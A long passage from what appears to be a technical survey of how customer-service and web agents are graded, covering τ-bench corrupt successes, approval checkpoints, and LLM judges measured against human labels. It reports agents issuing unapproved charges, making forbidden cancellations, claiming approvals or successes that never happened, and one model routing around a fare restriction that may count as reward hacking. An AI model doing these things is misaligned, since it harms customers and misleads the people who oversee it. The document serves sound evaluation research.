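Manual review rules this out for the airline runs. Cao and colleagues read all 131 successes that the judge had marked as corrupt and confirmed 30 of GPT-5's 32, 34 of Kimi's 36 and 60 of Mistral's 63, which is 94% to 95% for each model. GPT-5 succeeded in 60% of its runs on the 50 airline tasks, which is 120 runs. About 90 of those were clean, and the judge wrongly failed two of the clean runs, or roughly 2%.

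The retail results, which include the reversal and the fall to 0.24, did not get the same full review. Cao and colleagues instead checked a random sample of 150 of the judge's findings and confirmed 134, or 89%. For two types of error involving actions that the task did not call for, they also compared the agent's calls with the answer key, which supported about 90% of the judge's findings. This comparison is a weaker test because an action missing from the key can still be legitimate.

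If the 89% figure also holds for the judge's retail verdicts, the judge wrongly failed about 4% of GPT-5's clean runs. Pass^4 magnifies such errors because one false alarm in four attempts is enough to lose a task, but they would lower GPT-5's score only from 0.58 to about 0.50. Kimi's lead over Mistral is even less sensitive to judge errors. If the judge was equally accurate for both models, Mistral would regain the lead only if fewer than about 39% of the "corrupt" verdicts were right.

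The manual review covered only runs that the judge had marked as corrupt, so it does not measure how many corrupt runs the judge missed. There may be many, since Advani found that LLM judges tend to accept an agent's confident closing message. The researchers also knew the judge's verdict when they read each run, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

The simulated customer caused some of the faults. It sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no turn in which to act. Four of Mistral's 14 execution-consistency failures arose this way, though those runs may also have failed another check.

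### A wrong word and a wrong charge

The gate gives all faults equal weight. Kimi failed one run because it told a customer that basic economy tickets cannot be modified but did not mention that the customer could upgrade the cabin. Mistral failed a run because of its $209 charge, and the two runs count equally in the totals. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting faults by risk.

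An unauthorized refund would normally not reach the gate. It changes the database, so the run fails τ-bench's own test unless the answer key contains the same refund. Most policy violations in successful runs are therefore of other kinds, such as forbidden offers, needless transfers to a human, and charges the customer had not confirmed.

There are exceptions. In one run Mistral canceled a booking for an ineligible reason, and in another it changed a booking's destination, which the policy forbids. Both runs passed, probably because the answer keys contained the forbidden changes. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found nine such contradictions between answer key and policy in the original airline tasks, including cancellations and a destination change that the policy rules out. An agent that follows the policy on such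 a task fails the test.

Fewer successes count as corrupt when policy compliance is the only test. The judge found a policy breach in 13 of GPT-5's 120 airline successes (11%), 14 of Kimi's 96 (15%) and 23 of Mistral's 80 (29%). Under the full gate, the rates were 27%, 38% and 78%. The models still differ widely on the policy-only test, but corrupt successes are a minority for all three.

But that count leaves out some serious harm. The agent told the customer whose flight left at 11 p.m. that it left at 5 p.m., so the customer could have waited six hours at the airport. This was a failure of data faithfulness, and no rule about refunds or cancellations would have caught it. The type of check a run fails is therefore a poor guide to how serious the fault is. A company could fail any run in which the agent charged an amount the customer had not agreed to or gave a wrong time or price, and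 report the rate of lesser misstatements separately.

Failed runs also differ in severity, which a pass rate doesn't measure. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 airline tasks in which the customer presses the agent to break the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade.

### Good service that fails the test

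An agent that did nothing wrong can also fail the goal-state check. Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 original airline tasks. These were the nine tasks whose answer keys contradicted the policy, eight with ambiguous instructions, and eight with database or grading errors. Removing them raised the average pass^5 of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the average on the removed tasks was only about 1.6%.

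Some of the excluded tasks may be hard rather than faulty, because the researchers began their search with tasks that nearly every agent failed. But a separate review at Amazon flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of the excluded ones. The airline *Benchmark* page on Princeton's HAL leaderboard for agents now offers a cleaned set of 26 tasks.

Correcting the answer keys does not help when the designers missed a good solution. In one of GPT-5's runs, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a basic economy ticket. The agent correctly refused to cancel it, change the date or add insurance afterwards. It then found real flights and offered a new booking for $186. The simulated customer accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never made the booking, and the run passed.

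With one more turn, the agent would have made the booking and failed, because any change to the database counted as an error. Yet a new booking would have satisfied the task's natural-language assertions, which required only that the agent leave the original ticket alone. Cao and colleagues call this arguably the best customer service in all the runs, although the agent also tried to transfer the customer after she had refused a transfer. A second run followed the same pattern, with a $771 booking for a grieving widower.

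Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes a τ²-bench task in which a distressed customer wants to move a basic economy flight by two days. The policy does not allow changes to basic economy flights, so the benchmark expects a refusal. But the policy also states that "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights." Opus 4.5 worked out that the restriction would no longer apply after a cabin upgrade, so it upgraded the cabin and then changed the flights. The run failed because the database no longer matched the goal state.

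Whether the agent deserved to pass depends on how one reads the policy. Each of the two steps is allowed, the customer gets the flight he needs, and the airline collects a higher fare. But together the steps get around a restriction that the airline placed on its cheapest tickets. Anthropic calls the solution legitimate but adds that finding clever ways around intended limits could count as reward hacking in other settings. Under the policy as written, a pass seems right, as long as the agent told the customer what the upgrade would cost and he agreed.

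τ²-bench failed Opus 4.5 for using the cabin upgrade, while Cao and colleagues' judge failed Kimi for not mentioning it. An agent given Opus's task could satisfy both graders only by telling the customer about the upgrade without carrying it out.

Narrower checks would accept more good solutions. If the grader for the family emergency had checked only that the original ticket was untouched, the new booking would have passed. But it would also have passed an agent that canceled one of the customer's other trips by mistake, an error that comparing the whole database catches. Zhu and colleagues recommend keeping the full comparison and accepting every final state that a successful agent could reach. For the emergency task, those states would include the original database and the same database with a new booking that the customer had approved. The designers had not included Opus 4.5's solution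 among the accepted states, and they could learn that it belonged there only by reading a run that their grader had failed.

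## Permission before action: grading approval checkpoints

The cabin upgrade that Opus 4.5 found was acceptable only if the customer knew the price and agreed to pay it. A company can make this a general rule by adding an approval checkpoint, where the agent must get permission from a person or another system before it acts. Checkpoints make the most sense for actions that are costly or hard to undo, such as payments and deletions.

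τ-bench has a rule of this kind. Its policies require the agent to get an explicit yes from the customer before it changes the database, but its grader doesn't look for the yes. Suppose one agent asks before returning a customer's water bottle and another returns it without asking. Both make the same call, which writes the same record, so the final databases match. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, acknowledge that an agent can break the confirmation rule and still earn full marks, which makes the run a corrupt success.

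As with the eligibility check, a test designer can catch some breaches by including a case where the agent should not act, such as a customer who says no on hearing the price. When the customer would have said yes, the result is the same whether or not the agent asked first, so the grader has to read the conversation.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) gives an idea of how often agents try to act without confirmation. It tested software that blocks tool calls that would break a policy. In 1,368 runs on τ²-bench's retail tasks, the software blocked 153 calls, 27 of them over missing confirmation. Those 27 calls affected at most 2% of the runs, though other agents could do better or worse. Of the 131 runs with a blocked call, 108 still completed the task.

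### What makes an approval valid

In the refund example, suppose the customer has lost the headphones' case and the shop's rules reduce the refund from $60 to $40. The agent asks whether to refund $40, and the customer says yes. The agent then calls issue_refund with $60.

A grader that checks only whether approval came before the payment would pass this run. A full check has five parts, and a refund can fail any of them.

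| What the grader must establish | How a refund can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The action needed approval | The agent asks for permission to look up the order, which needs none |
| The request came before the action | The agent pays $40 and then asks whether that is all right |
| The request described the same action and arguments | The customer approves $40 and the agent pays $60 |
| The right party agreed | The agent relies on an approval from another customer |
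| Nothing material changed in between | A colleague refunds the order while the agent waits for an answer, and the agent pays again |

Comparing databases would catch the $60 payment as a wrong amount, because the correct database shows $40. It would not check whether the customer had approved the payment. If the shop really owed $60 and the agent had misquoted it as $40, the payment would match the correct database even though the customer had agreed to a different amount. That mismatch favors the customer, but the Mistral agent that quoted $69 for an upgrade and charged $209 made the same kind of mistake at the customer's expense.

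Results can depend heavily on which actions need approval. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often agents made unauthorized changes. The rate was 15.2% under its default rules, 13.3% if permission to change a record covered every other change to that record, and 7.6% if only externally visible changes counted. The ranking of the models changed less than the rate. Benchmark developers should therefore publish the list of actions that need approval along with the score.

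Code can easily check whether the agent asked for approval before acting. Comparing the request with the action is harder, because the agent usually asks in ordinary prose and an LLM judge has to work out what the customer agreed to. A developer can avoid this by making the agent request approval through a tool that takes the name and arguments of the function it wants to call. If the customer sees those same values, code can compare the approved call with the one the agent made and detect a difference such as $40 in one and $60 in the other.

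Who can approve an action depends on whose interests the rule protects. A customer can accept a $40 refund but can't authorize the shop to pay more than its rules allow. The grader should look for the approval in the person's own message or the approval system's log, because coding agents in real sessions have claimed approvals that nobody gave.

SafeActBench checks several of these conditions with plain code. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces the benchmark, which has 656 cases in six areas, including customer service and healthcare operations. Each case lists the facts, sometimes including authorization, that the agent must establish before it acts. The grader records where each fact came from and which person or item it describes. Another user's authorization doesn't count, and neither does the amount of a different charge, even if the amounts are equal.

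Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code answered correctly in 97.7% of 86 cases where it only had to judge whether a proposed action should go ahead. It succeeded in 60.3% of 131 other cases, where it had to gather the evidence and take one action itself. Lin and colleagues found that agents usually carried out a single action correctly once they had the required evidence, so most failures happened before that point. However, the scores cover every kind of evidence and don't show how often agents skipped an approval.

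### Asking too little and asking too often

Two rates describe how well an agent uses its checkpoints:

Confirmation recall = actions that needed approval and that the agent asked about first / all actions that needed approval

Needless-request rate = actions that needed no approval but that the agent asked about anyway / all actions that needed no approval

Suppose a test contains 10 payments that need approval and 40 lookups that don't. An agent asks before 9 of the payments and 4 of the lookups, so its recall is 90% and its needless-request rate is 10% of lookups. The customer sees 13 requests, though, and 4 of them, or 31%, are needless. An agent that asked before every call would have perfect recall but would be very annoying to use. It could also be less safe, because people who have to approve everything may stop reading what they approve.

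OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in January 2025. The company's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a trial of 100 typical requests without safeguards. The agent made 13 errors, of which 8 were easy to reverse. The other 5 included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI then trained the model to ask before actions such as purchases and emails, which it estimates cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. On 607 tasks across 20 categories of risky action, average recall was 92%, meaning the share of actions needing confirmation for which the agent asked.

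Later results list the most serious actions separately. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports an overall recall of 91.0%, with 99.9% for high-stakes messages and 100% for financial transactions and changes to who can edit a document. OpenAI believes the overall figure understates the agent's recall, because many of the apparent failures were errors in the evaluation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) gives scores of 1.00 for financial transactions, 0.98 for high-stakes communication and 0.94 for other confirmations. It doesn't define those scores, so they may not be directly comparable with the earlier recall figures.

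None of these three sets of results shows how often the agent asked for permission unnecessarily, or whether it described the action correctly when it asked. An agent that asked to pay $40 and then paid $60 might count as having asked.

By September 2026, OpenAI was also measuring the harm that confirmations are meant to prevent. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in simulated workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and easily confused items. OpenAI ran each model with and without a confirmation policy, which is instructions on when to stop and ask the user. The policy is on by default for users. The table shows how often each unwanted outcome occurred.

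| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy helped Sol a lot, especially with transactions. Astra rarely caused harm even without it, and its overall improvement of 0.4 points could be due to chance. These figures are closer to what users care about than recall is, but an agent that did nothing would score a perfect 0% on every row. They need a completion rate beside them, ideally one that counts only tasks the agent completed within the rules.

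### Completion under policy

*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for agents that use websites, has a score of that kind. It attaches 3,057 policies to 375 tasks in three business applications. The policies cover six areas, including user consent and the order of authority. The consent policies require the agent to ask before irreversible operations, such as deleting a customer record. Under the order of authority, the organization's rules outrank the user's wishes. If the organization requires new code repositories to be private, the agent may not create a public one, even at the user's request.

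The score, completion under policy, is the share of tasks the agent completed without breaking any policy. It is much like Cao and colleagues' gated success.

Three agents completed 24.3% of the tasks on average, but only 15.0% without violating a policy, so about 38% of the completed tasks involved a violation. All three used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and the rates are long out of date. The rate of completion without a violation was 18.2% on tasks with one policy and 7.1% on tasks with five or more. More policies give the agent more chances to break one, but tasks with many policies may also be harder to complete.

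As with gated success, one missed confirmation lowers the score as much as several serious breaches. A second measure, the risk ratio, helps distinguish them by dividing the violations in each area by the number of policies in that area. A developer mainly worried about missing consent can look at the consent ratio alone. That ratio still gives an unapproved deletion the same weight as an unapproved form submission if the policies cover both.

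### Four graders on the same runs

A company running an agent for real customers usually has no answer key, so it may rely on an LLM judge to notice when the agent does something it shouldn't. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested how well this works on 2,160 runs of τ²-bench. The agents, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, each attempted 90 airline and retail tasks three times under each of four safety settings.

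Im scored every run in four ways:

- **Benchmark score.** τ²-bench's own grader compares the run with its answer key.
- **LLM judge.** GPT-4.1 mini reads the conversation and tool calls, without the answer key or the company's policy.
- **LLM judge with policy.** The same model also gets the policy.
- **Write check.** A simple rule, with no model involved, compares whether the task called for a write action with whether one took place. The run passes if the two agree.

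When the judge graded the same run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark score on only 56.2% of the 2,160 runs, and it was more lenient in nearly all the disagreements. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark failed, and failed only 17 that the benchmark passed.

To find out which grader was right, Im and a colleague labeled 120 of the runs by hand without seeing the answer key or any grader's verdict. They judged whether the agent handled the task correctly, followed the policy, and made the right decision about changing the database. Im chose the runs to cover different kinds of disagreement and weighted them to estimate results for the full set. By that estimate, the judge wrongly passed about 40% of all runs on task correctness and wrongly failed about 2%.

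Eleven of the 120 runs contained a forbidden write, a change that the agent should not have made. In a typical case, a customer asked to cancel a flight, and the agent canceled it even though the airline's policy did not allow that. The customer's consent was not enough to permit the cancellation. The conversation ended politely, and the judge passed the run.

The original judge passed all 11 forbidden writes, with or without the policy. It had seen shortened transcripts, so Im repeated the test with the full text and added two stronger models. The table compares these judges with the write check and the benchmark score. The 53 faulty runs include the 11 forbidden writes and runs where a necessary change was missing or wrong. The 55 correct runs are those the two people approved on all three questions.

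| Grader | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Faulty runs caught (of 53) | Correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Write check | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Benchmark score | 0 | 40 | 9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was a much better judge than the older models but still passed 6 of the 11 forbidden writes. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 correct runs, which would make it useless for most purposes.

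The write check's perfect result on forbidden writes was guaranteed. Im counted a run among the 11 only if it contained a write that the answer key did not call for, and the check fails every run with such a write. The judges' misses are more informative, because two people had confirmed that these writes were wrong.

The column for all 53 faulty runs gives a fairer comparison. The write check caught 24 of them and Sol without the policy caught 34, although Sol also failed more of the correct runs. Im found no significant difference between the two in agreement with the human labels, but a test on only 120 labeled runs could easily have missed a real difference.

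### What the write check needs in advance

The write check depends on whether the agent should change the database in each task. Im counted a task as calling for a write if the benchmark's list of correct actions for that task included at least one write action.

This is much less work than specifying the whole correct database, and Im suggests that companies could record the same fact for each type of request. That would work for requests the agent must always refuse, but not for refunds, where the right action depends on the order. Someone would have to check each customer's eligibility to establish whether a payment was expected, and that check is part of the agent's job.

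The write check also doesn't test the content of a change. If the customer approves a $40 refund and the agent refunds $60, the run passes because the task called for a write and one took place. In 25 of the 29 faulty runs that the check missed, the agent made an expected change but got its content or timing wrong.

The check also doesn't test whether the agent got permission, so an agent that correctly refunds $40 without asking anyone would pass. Im's human labels may not catch this either. The two labelers initially agreed on policy compliance in only 65% of the runs, so they met and decided to judge compliance by the final state, which doesn't show whether anyone approved the action. The study shows that judges often overlook forbidden changes, but it doesn't measure how well they notice missing approvals.

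A company could combine the write check with the approval tool described earlier. The write check would catch changes in cases where nobody should make one. In the other cases, the tool's log would show whether the right person had approved the exact change.

### Approval by another model

The four safety settings tested whether software could stop forbidden writes before they happened. In the first, the agent had no added checks and made a forbidden write in 60 of 540 runs (11.1%). Of those 60 runs, 58 were among the 300 airline runs and 2 were among the 240 retail runs.

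The other settings added gates, which are checks that run before a write action:

- **Verification.** GPT-4.1 mini reviews the proposed write against the policy. If it objects, the system records the objection but lets the write go ahead.
- **Correction.** The agent also sees the objection and can revise its action up to twice. The last version then goes ahead, even if the reviewer still objects.
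- **Safe termination.** If the reviewer still objects after the revisions, the system blocks the write and ends the run.

Only the last setting could refuse permission, so Im compared it with the runs without gates. The gates did not significantly reduce forbidden writes for either model in either domain. The most promising result was for GPT-4.1 mini on the airline tasks. In matched pairs of runs, 11 forbidden writes occurred only without the gates and 4 only with them, a difference that could be due to chance. For GPT-4.1 on the retail tasks, the gates turned 17 passes on the write check into failures and only 4 failures into passes, but this difference was also not significant after Im corrected for the number of comparisons.

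Im traced two of the retail failures to gaps in the evidence sent to the reviewer. To save space, the system sent only the 20 most recent messages and cut each one to 800 characters. If the total was still longer than 6,000 characters, it sent only the last 8 messages. In one run, the order's status appeared 950 characters into a tool result, so the reviewer never saw it and kept rejecting a valid change until the system ended the run. In the other, the system had dropped the messages in which the customer proved their identity. The reviewer objected that nobody had verified the customer, and the agent gave up on a valid cancellation and return.

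The 800-character limit cut 59.4% of the tool results for retail and 27.5% for the airline. But Im examined only a few runs in detail and did not measure how much of the overall result the missing evidence explains.

The missing evidence can explain why the gates blocked valid changes, but it doesn't fully explain why they let forbidden ones through. The choice of reviewer may also have mattered. GPT-4.1 mini approved the writes, and when it acted as a judge with the policy and the full transcript, it passed all 11 forbidden writes. A stronger reviewer might stop more of them, but Sol's results as a judge suggest that such a reviewer could also block many valid requests. Im did not repeat the experiment with a repaired evidence summary, so it is unclear how well the gates would work if the reviewer saw the whole conversation.

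## Language models that grade the whole run

Im's judges passed most of the forbidden writes even though they read whole conversations. By contrast, reviewers confirmed nearly all the faults that Cao and colleagues' GPT-5 judge found in airline runs. One likely reason for the difference is that the GPT-5 judge had the answer key and a list of specific checks. Several research teams have since tested how much a judge's accuracy depends on what it is shown and what it is asked to look for.

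### What the judge reads

An LLM judge receives one long prompt, which usually contains the user's request, the rules the agent had to follow, the run itself and a rubric. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) gives the judge three lines for each step: the agent's reasoning, its tool call and the tool's result. The judge has to comment on every step before it reaches a verdict. It then names the first faulty step, picks a fault type from a list and states how confident it is.

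The main reason to use a judge is that it doesn't need a reference trajectory, so it can apply a written rule to a route that nobody foresaw.

But judges make mistakes that code would not. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists three that are specific to trajectories: preferring a longer run whether or not the extra steps helped, overlooking a call to a function that doesn't exist, and overlooking a wrong argument.

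### Judges against expert reviewers

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) provides an early baseline. Six experts reviewed 1,302 runs by web-browsing agents and recorded whether each run succeeded, caused side effects or got stuck repeating the same actions. The researchers compared 12 LLM judges with the experts. The best judge, based on GPT-4o, recognized 83.1% of the successful runs, but 30% of the runs it passed had failed.

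The benchmarks' own coded graders had the opposite problem. They passed only 55.9% of the successful runs, though just 16% of the runs they passed were failures. One grader rejected an answer that named Acadia National Park in a full sentence because it accepted only the park's name by itself.

Neither the coded graders nor the language model judges ranked the agents reliably. On WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, the experts found that GPT-4o succeeded in 42.3% of its runs and Qwen2.5-VL in 33.3%. But the coded graders and the GPT-4o judge both ranked Qwen2.5-VL higher.

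The judges often accepted the agent's own account. In one run, the agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. *OmniStepBench* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a newer benchmark. A second model audited some of the judge's positive scores and rejected 143 of them, often because the judge had counted plausible text as completed work.

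All these models are out of date, and stronger judges should do better. The expert labels are also imperfect, since two experts who reviewed the same run agreed on whether it succeeded only 89.3% of the time.

### A support desk with planted faults

Mohammadi avoided human labels by planting the faults. The test simulates a support desk that handles refunds, much like the shop in the refund example. A script produced 100 clean runs by carrying out each request correctly. It verified the customer, looked up the order, read the policy, checked eligibility, paid the refund or passed the case to a human, and replied.

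Code makes each faulty run by changing one thing in a clean run and replaying the run, so the tool results still come from the simulated software. There are 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six fault types.

| Fault | What the planted change does | Result still correct? | Reply changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | Yes | No |
| Invented argument | Requests the policy for a product code that doesn't exist | Yes | No |
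| Skipped check | Pays the full price without checking eligibility | In half the runs | No |
| Ignored result | Checks eligibility, then pays more than the authorized amount | No | No |
| Early stop | Ends the run before paying or escalating | No | Yes |
| Unsupported claim | Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | Yes |

Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model with 14 billion parameters, graded the runs in two setups. In one, it received only the request and the reply. In the other, it received every step and had to check each one against the written procedure. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B also checked each step. For comparison, a program applied eight coded rules.

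| Grader | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B judge, request and reply only | 61% | 33% | +0.16 |
| 14B judge, checks each step | 86% | 0% | +0.83 |
| 14B judge, majority of three step checks | 84% | 1% | +0.81 |
| 8B judge, checks each step | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |
| Eight coded rules | 67% | 0% | +0.60 |

### Why recall misleads

Recall is the share of faulty runs that a judge flags. The 8B judge had the highest recall of the five, but it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one. Its F1 score was also fairly high, at 0.85, but only because three quarters of the runs were faulty.

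The reply-only judge's 61% is misleading in a less obvious way. Four of the fault types leave the reply unchanged, so the judge received the same text for the faulty run as for the clean run it came from. It couldn't have detected these faults, yet its recall on them ranged from 34% to 76% because it flagged the matching clean runs just as often. For full-price refunds, it flagged 13 of 17 clean runs.

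Mohammadi therefore compares each faulty run with its own clean original:

Paired discrimination = flag rate on the faulty runs − flag rate on the clean runs they came from

Scores range from 0 for a judge that flags faulty and clean runs equally often, whatever its recall, to 1 for a judge that flags every faulty run and no clean one. The judge that sees only the reply scores exactly 0 on the four fault types that leave the reply unchanged. Its overall score of +0.16 comes entirely from early stops and unsupported claims.

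Subtracting the overall rates, 61% minus 33%, would give 0.28, which is too generous. Many of the planted faults are in cases where a refund is due, and this judge flags many clean runs in those cases too. Pairing removes that effect. (It covers 251 of the 300 faults, because the judges never graded the clean originals of the other 49.)

Recall can also change when the test stays the same. In October 2026 Mohammadi repeated the reply-only test with a newer version of the software that runs the model. Recall on those four fault types fell to between 20% and 26%, while discrimination stayed at 0.

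A stronger model can't make up for missing input either. Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, describes an agent that wrongly reported that nobody had created a certain company web page on a given day. Two frontier models, shown only the question and the answer, scored the response 0.90 and 0.85 out of 1. A simple check of the agent's log showed that it had never opened the page.

### Seeing the steps and being told to check them

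The 14B judges differed both in their instructions and in what they were given, so Mohammadi tested the effect of each difference separately. On the faults that leave the reply unchanged, the judge scored +1.00 when it was given the steps and told to check each one. It scored +0.69 when it was given the steps but told to judge only the reply, and about 0 when it was told to check each step but given only the reply.

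So the judge needed to see the steps to catch any of these faults, but the instruction also helped. Without the instruction, the judge still flagged every refund that skipped the check or paid the wrong amount, but only 32 of the 50 invented arguments and 6 of the 50 wrong tools.

Although the judge checked every step, it flagged only 9 of the 50 unsupported claims in the agent's replies. Eight of those were the same sentence, which promised a €10 voucher as an apology, and the judge caught only 1 of the other 42. In one run, the agent told the customer that it had also canceled a subscription, although no subscription appeared in the record. The judge found all six steps correct and passed the run with a confidence of 0.92.

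Running the judge three times and taking the majority verdict tripled the cost and did not help, because when the judge missed a claim, it usually missed it all three times. A separate prompt that compares each statement in the reply with the tool results seems more promising, but Mohammadi did not test one.

### From 100 clean runs to live traffic

The step-checking judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but its true rate could still be above zero. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is the false-alarm rate f at which 100 clean runs in a row would have a 2.5% chance:

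(1 − f)¹⁰⁰ = 0.025, so f ≈ 3.62%

The judge's false alarm rate matters because faults are usually much rarer in real use than in the test. Suppose the judge grades 10,000 runs and 5% of them are faulty. At 86% recall, it flags about 429 of the 500 faulty runs. If it never flags a clean run, its precision, the share of flagged runs that are really faulty, is 100%. If it flags 3.62% of the 9,500 clean runs, that adds 344 false alarms, and precision falls to 429/773, or about 55%.

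The test can't distinguish these two cases. To be confident of at least 90% precision at this fault rate, a developer would need about 735 clean runs without a false alarm. The reply-only judge would have 9% precision, so a person reviewing its flags would find about ten clean runs for every faulty one.

### A rule that copied the script

The eight coded rules caught every fault of four types, but no wrong-tool faults or unsupported claims. None of the rules required the agent to read the policy, and none checked the text of the reply.

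Mohammadi later wrote a ninth rule that requires the script's exact sequence of calls. It caught all 50 wrong-tool faults and flagged none of the clean runs, which could not have failed it because the script had produced them.

The rule did much worse on runs by a real agent. Qwen2.5 14B handled 60 requests as the agent, and 47 of its runs passed both the eight rules and a check of the result. The sequence rule flagged 27 of those 47. In 25 of them the agent escalated the case more than once, in 17 it escalated without checking eligibility, and in 2 it looked up the customer twice. (Some runs did more than one of these.)

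A looser version that allowed extra calls, much like in-order match, still flagged the 17 runs with no eligibility check. Whether those runs were faulty is debatable. The written procedure requires the check before the agent moves any money, but these agents paid nothing and passed the case to a human. If the policy already shows that an item is non-refundable, the check adds little.

### Faults that nobody planted

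The other 13 of the 60 runs failed the rules or ended with the wrong result, and all 13 were early stops. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of them, although it had caught 44 of the 50 planted early stops in the same round of tests. The planted early stops all ended with a message that the agent was looking into the problem, while the seven that the judge missed ended with replies that sounded as though the agent had resolved the problem.

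The judge also flagged 4 of the 47 runs that had passed, each of which repeated a call. If those four flags are false alarms and 5% of runs are faulty, the same calculation gives a precision of about 22%. That figure is very rough because it rests on a few runs in which the same model was both agent and judge.

The high scores on planted faults also call for some caution because the judge's prompt listed types of fault, and some of its examples matched the planted faults exactly. For instance, its example of using the wrong tool was looking up the order a second time instead of reading the policy. A developer who doesn't know in advance how an agent will fail can't give a judge examples that match so closely.

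The study also covers one support desk and two small models that run on a single workstation. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates can depend on the runs it reads, so a rate measured on one agent may not hold for another. A developer therefore has to test the judge on runs by the agent it will grade.

### Grading every step against human labels

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 real agent runs by five models on tasks from four existing benchmarks, including BFCL and τ²-bench. Human annotators labeled each of the 8,509 steps as correct and useful (+1), neutral (0) or wrong (−1). The neutral label covers reasonable exploration, such as trying a web page that turns out to be offline.

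After a wrong step, every later step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. If the agent in the refund example paid without checking eligibility, both the payment and the message confirming it would count as wrong.

Two annotators labeled each run separately and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. On the harder tasks they could see labels suggested by three language models, which may have influenced them. A second group labeled 100 of the runs without suggestions and matched the final labels on 84.1% of the steps.

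Fan and colleagues then tested 20 models as judges. Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning turned on did best, with 81.6% of its step labels matching the human labels. It was much worse at finding where a run first went wrong, and named the right step, or correctly found no error, in 65.8% of the runs. On the longest quarter of the runs, this score fell by 11 to 22 points for the models tested.

The judges tended to label too many steps as correct and had the most trouble with neutral steps. A judge can score well on step accuracy, as on recall, without telling good steps from bad. By a rough calculation from the published shares, a judge that labeled every step as correct would match about 63% of the human labels, while Llama 3.3 70B matched only 54.4%.

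The share of correct steps is also a poor way to compare agents. The smallest of the five agents, Qwen3-4B, completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it often gave up early and had less time to make mistakes.

Step labels can still help choose between several attempts at the same task. On GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that is separate from Gaia2, an agent tried each task eight times and a judge picked one attempt. When DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning was the judge and picked the first attempt it rated as successful, 56.6% of its picks were correct. When it used step labels to choose among the attempts it rated as successful, this rose to 64.2%. A perfect judge would have reached 77.4%. The published percentages fit a set of 53 tasks, so the gain is probably only about four tasks.

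### Grading against the agent's own evidence

The TRACE method takes another approach to grading without a reference. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, have the judge compare the agent's reasoning with an "evidence bank". This is a running list of every tool call, its arguments and its result. The judge uses it for three scores:

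- **Efficiency.** After a correct answer, the judge picks out the smallest set of entries that supports it. The score is the size of that set divided by the number of entries in the bank. If four of five calls were needed, the score is 0.8.
- **Hallucination.** For each step, the judge decides whether the agent's reasoning follows from the evidence collected so far. The score is the share of steps where it does not.
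- **Adaptivity.** When a tool is unavailable, the judge decides whether the agent's next step acknowledges this and tries a sensible alternative.

To test the method, Kim and colleagues built a set of 761 runs, some with planted faults. With the evidence bank, GPT-4.1's accuracy at finding unnecessary steps rose from 81.5% to 94.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 55.7% to 70.5%. The gains in spotting hallucinations were smaller for most models. On a second set of 735 runs, which contained no reasoning text, the evidence bank made little difference except for Llama 3.1 8B.

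TRACE also worked well on tasks with several valid paths. On correct, efficient runs that differed only in the order of their calls, GPT-4.1 averaged 96.9% with TRACE and 84.0% with PIPA, an earlier method that checks whether each step is consistent with the ones before.

These accuracy figures may be somewhat high. GPT-4o wrote the altered runs, and the researchers kept only those that passed three further checks by language models. A person inspected a sample of the checks and agreed with 98.8% of them. Keeping only runs on which language models agree probably removes some of the cases a judge would find hardest.

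The efficiency score is also unsuitable for tasks with mandatory checks. In the refund example, a judge might decide that the order record and the payment are enough to support the reply "I have refunded $60." Run A, which made all five calls, would then score 2/5. Run C, which broke the shop's rule by skipping the eligibility check, would score higher, at 2/4.

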